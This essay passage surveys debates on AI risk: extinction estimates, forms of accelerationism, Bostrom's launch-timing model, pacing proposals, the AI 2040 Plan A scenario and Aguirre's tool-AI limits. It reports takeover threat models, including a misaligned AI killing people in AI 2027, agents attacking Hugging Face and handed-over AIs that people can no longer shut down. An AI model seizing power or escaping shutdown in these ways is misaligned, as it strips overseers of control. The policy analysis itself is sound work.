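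Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with him but saw only a one-in-five chance of it being built would put the overall risk at about 20%, the figure Alexander gave in June. Alexander might reach that figure by thinking superintelligence is very likely to be built but usually survivable.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, but only 5% for the same outcome caused by AI in any way, even though the second question includes every case covered by the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so some of the difference may be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

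Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable records or laws for predicting human extinction by AI. Pinker calls the estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). The lack of records and laws is a good reason to distrust the difference between 10% and 20%, but it doesn't make the risk small, and a government that prepares as if the risk were negligible is also relying on an estimate.

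Pinker and Alexander disagree more about these numbers than about policy. Robbins points out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate but not ban it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Those measures would probably also reduce the risk from a misaligned superintelligence, though Yudkowsky and Soares would consider them hopelessly inadequate.

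### The complaint about machine gods

The political scientist Henry Farrell objects to how both sides pose the question. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he complains that talk of "machine gods" leaves people asking only whether the god will be good or evil. He and his co-authors prefer to treat AI as a social and cultural technology, one in a long history of ways societies handle more information than any individual can. He cites the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in a model that produces an original idea, rather than see it as the end of their profession.

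Farrell also considers the usual worry about alignment improbable because it depends on three claims all being true. He thinks it extremely likely that intelligence greater than ours is possible, but very unlikely that high intelligence requires strong intentions of its own, and very unlikely that current designs lead to superintelligence. If the probabilities were 95%, 10% and 10%, for example, their product would be about 1%.

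This calculation makes the extinction argument look weaker than it is. Whether or not intelligence requires goals, companies already build agents that pursue them because customers find such agents useful. A superintelligence with a new design could also be just as dangerous. But Farrell's complaint about the debate doesn't depend on his probabilities. He accepts that he may be wrong and asks for a wider range of views. Legislators who think only about extinction could easily neglect who owns AI and who profits from it.

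Prospect goes further and accuses the AI industry of setting the terms of the debate. Alexander replies that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The surveys support his first point, since most respondents in 2024 were academics with no company affiliation.

### Two pictures of the same danger

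Doomers and Malthusians can imagine the same data centres full of AI workers, but they disagree about when people's fate is decided. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is decided when the first superintelligence is created, because people could not correct its goals afterwards. Malthusians argue that the danger comes from the competition that follows, even if every AI obeys.

Suppose researchers solve alignment in the valley where digital copies of workers drove down wages, so that every copy does exactly what its owner wants. The copies would not rebel, but alignment would not help tenants who live on their wages, because the owners would still compete, the copies would still multiply, and the wage would still fall to a tenth of what a person needs.

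Now suppose the council limits the number of copies to 100 and shares the fields equally among the valley's 400 people. Each person would have about two tonnes of grain a year from wages and rent, twice what they need. But if one of the copies were a superintelligence with the wrong goals, it could ignore the limit and take the fields.

Some remedies for one danger could make the other worse. Rival AIs might prevent each other from seizing power, but competition between their owners could push wages down. A singleton could stop that competition, but a misaligned superintelligence with no rivals would also be a singleton. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, one AI rules the world and kills people before Malthusian competition can make them poor.

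Humanity survives in the slowdown ending, but the Malthusian question remains open. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that governments would have to decide whether people could upload their brains and make any number of copies, but don't say what the governments decide. A long delay, like the one in *AI 2040*, would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it would protect people from competition only if governments also used that time to settle who could make copies and who would own the land.

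## Whether technological acceleration is good for people

Delaying superintelligence for a long time would give researchers time to work on alignment, but people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Accelerationists want faster technological or economic change, but they disagree so deeply about why, and about who should benefit, that some of them would consider others' success a disaster.

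### Four kinds of accelerationism

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, developed an especially dark form of accelerationism. He saw capitalism and technology as a single self-reinforcing process, since profits pay for better machines and better machines earn more profits. Land thought this process was already ceasing to serve human purposes and would eventually produce an intelligence with no use for people. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994). His forecast resembles gradual disempowerment, but he wanted the process to run faster for the sake of the intelligence it would create. Even if he was right that nobody can stop the process, that would not be a reason to speed it up.

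Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wanted almost the opposite. In their 2013 manifesto and their book *Inventing the Future* (2015), they argued that capitalism holds technology back, for example because firms that can hire cheap workers have little reason to buy machines. They called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the belief that people must earn their living. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) adds solar power, asteroid mining, meat grown from cells and free public services for everyone. All three writers want automation to give ordinary people more leisure. Their plan depends on political change coming before full automation, because workers can force owners to share the gains only while owners still need workers.

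The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants faster growth through free markets. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" but argues that the machine benefits people. Andreessen hopes it will make energy and intelligence so cheap that the Earth can support 50 billion people. He lists trust-and-safety teams and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress, and calls deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

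Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that civilisation should follow this tendency by expanding as fast as it can. Many people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles just want cheap energy and fewer rules. But the founders wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life, so the expansion they want is meant to benefit intelligence in general, whether or not it is human. Even if their physics is right, it isn't a reason to expand, just as the fact that fire spreads by using up energy isn't a reason to help it spread.

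### The case for speed

People have gained enormously from technology. In 1800 more than 40% of children died before the age of five, compared with about 4% today. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

If a new technology would save lives, more people die when it is delayed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago. Deaths caused by delay are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an earlier cure would have saved.

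Optimists also trust markets to correct mistakes. A company that sells a bad product loses customers to competitors with a better one, whereas a regulator who wrongly bans something may never discover the error. On this view, society learns more by trying things and fixing what goes wrong than by trying to foresee every problem.

People could keep using existing models during a pause in building more capable ones. Semafor's *View*, a column about *AI 2040*, predicts that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. If so, a pause would forgo fewer benefits than accelerationists suggest, though it would still delay any cure that only a more capable model could find.

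### The case against speed

The past may be a poor guide because people's work has always been valuable. Even so, workers could wait a long time for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, when employers needed more workers and could not easily replace them. Employers would not have that need after full automation.

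This objection applies as much to full automation itself as to its speed. A country that automated everything over sixty years instead of six would face the same problem unless it used the extra time to spread ownership.

The worry about errors is more relevant to speed, because trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can still change course. Companies sold leaded petrol for cars from 1923, and markets did not correct the mistake. Governments had to ban it, and the last ban came in Algeria in 2021. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains for most of a century, but people did eventually fix the mistake. They could not fix one that killed everyone, or one that gave permanent power to a dictator with an automated army.

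Institutions also adapt slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Within four years, the length of a presidential term, AI models went from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

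### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done far more good than harm but thought AI might be an exception, because it could produce a new kind of mind that would take control from people. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, and called this approach d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised and democratic, because he didn't want protection to depend on one powerful government or company.

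He favours better air filters, vaccines that factories can produce quickly, and far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in a room without harming people, all as defences against pandemics. He favours software mathematically proven to lack certain kinds of flaw as a defence against hackers. He likes Community Notes as a defence against misinformation, because this system on the social network X shows a correction only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

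Defensive and offensive technologies are often hard to separate. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had told a program built to design medicines and avoid toxic molecules to seek toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A tool that finds software flaws also helps whoever uses it first, and a defender has to fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

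Even a purely defensive technology can make an attack more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. But this objection applies to some technologies on Buterin's list more than others. An air filter can't be used to start a plague, for example, and a hospital that cleans its air doesn't endanger other hospitals. D/acc therefore works best as a way of choosing particular projects.

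Air filters would also do little against a superintelligence that could invent weapons nobody had thought of. Buterin accepted in January 2025 that defence might not advance fast enough. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, for example by requiring AI chips to receive regular authorisation from an international body.

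### Whether the course of technology is fixed

All this assumes that people can choose which technologies to develop. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, deny this in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*. They compare civilisation to a stream running down a valley, which no one steers. In their view, people discover technologies once the necessary earlier inventions exist, and competition makes them adopt whatever is useful. They conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone decides, so people might as well hasten it and enjoy the benefits sooner.

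Some historical evidence supports them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Peoples in the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, yet both developed farming, cities and writing. But some of their technology differed. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull a cart.

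People have also refused technologies they knew how to develop. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which helped ruin the supersonic airline business, and passengers crossed the Atlantic more slowly in 2010 than in 1990. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

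Someone who believes technological acceleration is inevitable can answer that these technologies offered modest benefits or had good substitutes. Few people want a clone, and Germans can get electricity in other ways. AI that could do any job would be far more tempting, and a country without it might lose a war. A ban can also be hard to enforce, even on a country that has agreed to it. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own.

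That is a good reason to doubt that any country could prevent full automation forever by itself, but it doesn't rule out influencing when automation arrives, what safeguards exist by then or who owns the machines. The date may matter more than anything else to someone who is eighty. Mechanize's founders accept that it can change, since there would otherwise be no point in starting a company to hasten automation.

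### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make human extinction a subject of serious research, surprised many readers with a paper on when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence is never built, everyone now alive will eventually die too. He deliberately considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

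His simplest model needs three numbers. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching it if

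(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, under assumptions that leave out much else.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 5% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives each person 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 expected years. After ten years the risk would be only 1.7%, but 22% of today's people would have died in the model, so the average would be about 1,080 years, 250 fewer than if AI were launched now.

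With a higher starting risk, it pays to wait as long as each year's improvement in safety outweighs the deaths from other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accordingly recommend waiting 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%. If research achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives 97% again, because waiting would cost lives without making anyone safer.

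Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each year than the one before, the wait, starting from a 50% risk, rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner.

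Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause is then about 16 months, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. He therefore advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Where tests can show how dangerous a system is, he thinks developers should base the length of the pause on the results.

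He warns that a badly run pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armies, work might move to less careful countries, or chips and methods might accumulate until progress resumed in a dangerous leap. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its head start to pause and take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

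### Objections to the calculation

The simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of one person in 40 each year gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first years. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about one in 130 each year. With real death rates, which rise slowly as today's population ages, the best delay would be roughly ten years instead of eight months if the risk starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, launching immediately would still be better than waiting, but only slightly.

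Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If it matters that they exist and live well, extinction is worse because it prevents all their lives too, while a delay harms them little unless something else wipes out humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose those other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research again cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. If the AI risk starts at 20%, it would be best to wait about 29 years, until it was just under 1%. The paper found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept more.

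In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of publishing his conclusion where policymakers might act on it while making it easy to disown as a mere calculation.

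In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people now alive don't just want more years for themselves, but also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for grandchildren favours delay while concern for grandparents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. His answer addresses affection between living people, but not the wish that humanity should continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse this moral view as a whole, but that it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies.

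Another reader objects that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and living longer would then be worse. The model does not include this possibility. Including it would favour waiting if the extra time made such tyranny less likely, but not if a long pause concentrated power further.

### The dispute in late 2026

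In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the American government to help develop the means to "pace" AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow the whole industry later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, mainly because AI was speeding up AI research and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly developers could lose control. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the internet, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an international arrangement that included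 China.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but governments did not. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard to tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

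The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a position close to Buterin's. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept that slowing AI could deprive people of cures and cheap robotic labour, but want the government to prepare in case automated research proves dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose setting danger thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want faster work on technologies that help society withstand disruption. They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

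Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern the technology, so it has no fixed probability. In the November essay, he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. He wants a law to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety improvements. But he opposes a complete pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. He considers the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few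 months apart in AI development.

*Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the delay is real. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and that its race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. Zvi also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

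In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

A six-week delay across the whole industry would do much more. If the risk of extinction were 20% and safety research reduced it by 10% a year, six weeks would lower the risk by about 0.24 percentage points, equivalent to saving 20 million lives. About seven million people would die of other causes during the delay. With a starting risk of 5%, the same delay would save the equivalent of only five million lives, so among people now alive, it would lose more lives than it saved.

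## Plans to keep people in charge by limiting AI

Most proposals for slowing AI leave open how the slowdown should end. *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) recommends that governments hold superintelligence back until 2040 and then trust AI with the most dangerous powers of the state. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025) argues that people should build capable tools but never superintelligence.

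### Plan A year by year

In this scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts. Without a deal, AI would take over AI research in 2030 and become superintelligent about a year later. *Introducing Plan A* explains that both governments fear social upheaval and cannot rule out human extinction. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The two countries stop training new models while they learn to inspect each other's data centres, but people can keep using existing models. Most of the world joins by the end of 2029.

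Training resumes in 2030 under new rules. Governments slow AI down whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish almost all their research, though not the finished models or their customers' conversations. The leading companies then have few secret methods, and dozens of others in many countries catch up. Progress also has to be reversible, so regulators prefer to improve AI by adding chips, which a country can later destroy along with the data centre, rather than by finding better algorithms, which people would still know.

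To make that threat credible, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy the chips before they could. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia, so each side would lose computing power rather than people.

In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments stop it from becoming more capable. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AIs from different companies monitor each other, and set billions of them to work on alignment. In 2040, once researchers are confident in the results, regulators begin to allow superintelligence.

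The AI Futures Project recommends this policy but does not expect governments to adopt it. It does predict what would happen if they did, including very fast economic growth. The writers chose to have America make only good choices in the story, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story's recommendations and forecasts are not always easy to separate. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained about this, and the group says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wishes it had done better.

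Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that five of the six authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. If governments tried it, one author, Eli Lifland, would expect a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of a great future. His figures for an unrestrained race are 25% and 10%. Combining the 3–15% range with his 42% gives a chance of about 1–6% that the world follows Plan A and ends up with a great future. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, says it is meant partly as a minimum standard against which voters can judge politicians' proposals.

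### Daily life in the 2030s

Growth during this "slowdown" would still be faster than any in economic history. American output grows by about 50% in 2032, then by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, according to Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). The participating countries limit the number of robots and chips to keep growth below 100% a year, because even a modest difference in growth could upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years.

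In the scenario, most people stop working as AI and robots go from doing about 20% of all work by value in 2032 to 85% in 2035. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, compared with about 60% of adults today. The version of the scenario that Hamamoto read in October shows a slower fall, from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

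In the scenario, the American government sells permits for robots and chips and pays most of the proceeds to adult citizens as a dividend. In Alexander's introduction, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But in the scenario itself, as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. These figures are in 2025 dollars, but the money would buy a different mix of things because manufactured goods and expert advice become very cheap while land becomes more expensive.

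Kokotajlo expects people to feel incredibly wealthy and to live, if they wish, in new flats built by robots. He is much less sure about their social lives. Political parties might break up and re-form around new questions, and new ideas, many of them from AI, might change people's religions. People would think at their usual speed but take advice from assistants that think a hundred times faster. By the late 2030s, lie detectors would work reliably on AIs and people. That would make treaties and politicians easier to trust, but a job applicant or husband who refused a test might have to explain why.

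Adults outside America and China, which has its own boom, receive far less from the dividend than Americans do, averaging $1,200 in 2032 and about $9,000 in 2035. An American's payment is about 37 times as large in 2032 and about 110 times as large in 2035. The authors call this gap a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair.

### Who governs after 2040

Alexander divides government into two layers. In 2040 people give AI the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. They keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the leader of China still make day-to-day decisions, and a parliament could presumably raise taxes or rewrite the school curriculum. But the AI would refuse a leader's order to help with a coup or launch an unprovoked nuclear strike. Alexander reasons that once AI is fully aligned, the remaining dangers come from misaligned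 people.

The boundary between the layers would be hard to draw. If a president postponed an election during a war, an AI that guards against coups would have to judge whether this was reasonable caution or a seizure of power, and nobody could overrule it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. By that definition the AI would rule, even if people went on passing ordinary laws. Constitutional courts make similar judgements today, but a country can replace its judges or amend its constitution. In the scenario, people gradually hand over so many institutions and machines that they could no longer shut the AIs down.

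The epilogue also proposes a way to share out space. As *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes it, people would receive claims to distant galaxies and could sell them. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. The supplement on space discusses making people wait before they sell, and releasing 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. One version reserves 10% for people who behaved altruistically.

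*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* welcomes this future but objects to letting people sell their claims. In the 1990s ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few men gained control of the economy. Selling a galaxy could be a worse mistake. If minds run on computers, people with more energy can live longer, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. One remedy would be to ban sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A reader of the scenario doubts that the rich could buy much, because all the money on Earth would not cover most people's shares. That would depend on how much sellers thought their claims were worth, and poor people might sell cheaply.

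Of the four tests of a human-centred future, Plan A does best on welfare, at least for Americans. Survival depends on solving alignment, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. People would have more control in the 2030s than they would in a race, because outsiders could see how companies train their AIs. But in 2040 people would give up the most important part of that control. Priority is the least certain. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. An AI perfectly aligned with a dictator might refuse to start a nuclear war but still help him silence his critics.

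### Tools instead of superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop before any such transfer. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and that a system with only one or two of these can still be a tool. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes far better than any person can, but it can't run a company or switch to another task on its own. A general assistant that answers questions and waits for instructions would also be a tool if its abilities stayed limited.

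Aguirre proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence with legal limits on the computation used to train a model (10^27 operations) and on how fast a model can run. Companies would have to account for the computing power they use. Those that built systems combining all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Safer systems would face lighter rules, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools.

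This plan does better than Plan A on control, because people would still make ordinary policy as well as have the final say. It could also preserve many jobs, since people would have to operate the tools. It would not guarantee priority, because a government could use very good tools to watch its citizens, and a few companies could own all the tools.

The main drawback is slower progress. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" where AI works by itself. Across many simulations, output grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the Agent World, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large. These results exclude the harms of a difficult transition, such as mass unemployment, and the risk of extinction. They are probably a fair guide to how much growth the world would give up under Aguirre's plan if agents turned out to be safe.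 It would also give up any cure that only superintelligence could find.

Plan A gives up less growth, but AI companies would lose their trade secrets, most people would lose their jobs, and everyone would have to accept an irreversible transfer of power.

Aguirre's boundary has become harder to defend since he revised the essay. A programmer can turn an assistant into an agent by letting it call itself repeatedly and giving it access to other software, and companies now sell agents that work for days. In early 2025, governments could have imposed the boundary mostly by banning future products. Now they would also have to ban popular existing ones, or accept today's agents and set the limit just above them.

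### Whether the economic forecast is credible

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accepts that superintelligence could arrive soon. But in *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that one absurd premise is a reason to dismiss a whole scenario, and he finds the growth forecast absurd. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, published in Faster, Please!, he writes that growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% until 2037, with employment falling to 12%, would certainly provoke an intense backlash. He points out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

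In reply to similar criticism from Krier, the group says it has explained at length why it expects explosive growth. It is unsure of the exact figures but confident that AI will transform the economy. Bayesian Investor, who largely supports the plan, expects growth of 30–60% a year instead. He thinks the limits on robots would slow the economy more than the group assumes.

The early dividend is at least consistent with the other figures. In 2032 America allows 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000. Selling all the permits in one year would raise $16 trillion, more than the $12 trillion needed to pay $45,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults.

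The later payments are harder to believe. American output is now a little over $30 trillion a year. If it reached $35 trillion in 2031 and then grew as the scenario describes, it would be about $310 trillion in 2035. Paying every adult $1 million would cost $270 trillion, or nearly 90% of that output. Totals like these mean less when prices change so much, but permit fees would still have to capture a very large share of the economy.

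Even so, Pethokoukis's principle is too strict. If output grew by 30% a year from 2032, it would reach about $100 trillion in 2035, and a quarter of that would still give each adult more than $90,000. Slower growth would also make the slowdown easier to manage. His point about a backlash is more damaging to the plan, which needs voters to support the deal for ten years while most of them lose their jobs.

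### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

Krier calls the politics naive. He thinks the group assumes that China will like the plan because it solves every problem, and he asks what would happen to Taiwan. The group answers that China would agree mainly because its present situation is terrible and will look worse as American AI improves. That is a plausible reason for China to sign, but a weaker reason to stay in the deal once Chinese companies have caught up, as the plan intends.

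After that, the threat to destroy data centres is supposed to stop both sides from cheating. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres in their country because it is an easy target for America. Zvi thinks Canadians would accept if it made economic sense.

The group doesn't expect the agreement to last forever. Alexander's examples are the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He also accepts that China might hide about 1.5% of its computing power. The group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan ends in 2040 rather than 2080.

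If a deal to limit AI collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that countries would spend the 2030s building up chips and algorithms, so a new race would be much faster and have more competitors. A country that broke the deal could immediately use every method that companies had published but regulators had banned. Destroying data centres would remove the chips but not the methods. Bayesian Investor replies that researchers would have learned more about alignment by then, which would make a late race safer. Whether this outweighs the extra speed depends on how much they had learned.

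Kokotajlo has since come to favour regulating American companies first. In August his group suggested that America do this and then try to extend the rules abroad. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slower progress in America would slow them too. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. A president could take this first step without China's consent, but it would not stop Chinese companies from eventually catching up.

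Krier also worries about the power the agreement would give governments if it worked. Officials would decide which research to forbid and how many robots and chips could exist, and he thinks people who fear powerful companies underestimate what powerful states have done. The authors reply that the American government can already inspect data centres and take control of companies in an emergency, and that publishing the research would let everyone else see what officials see. This is a good reply to concerns about secrecy, but publication alone doesn't stop a government from misusing its powers. The public would also need courts or elections that could remove the people responsible, which China doesn't have.

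### Cheaper computing

Both plans rely on advanced AI needing many expensive chips, which governments can count. Readers of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A would then make matters worse by requiring the discoverer's company to publish it. One reader wanted restrictions on what researchers could tell each other. An author replied that Plan A already slows work on algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

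Alexander concedes that no deal between countries that distrust each other could survive once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI. Plan A is designed to finish before then, but Aguirre's limits would have to last indefinitely. If better algorithms made each operation three times as useful every year, then in five years a model trained with the 10^27 operations he permits would be as capable as one trained today with 243 times as many. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would be inspecting ordinary laboratories and then homes.

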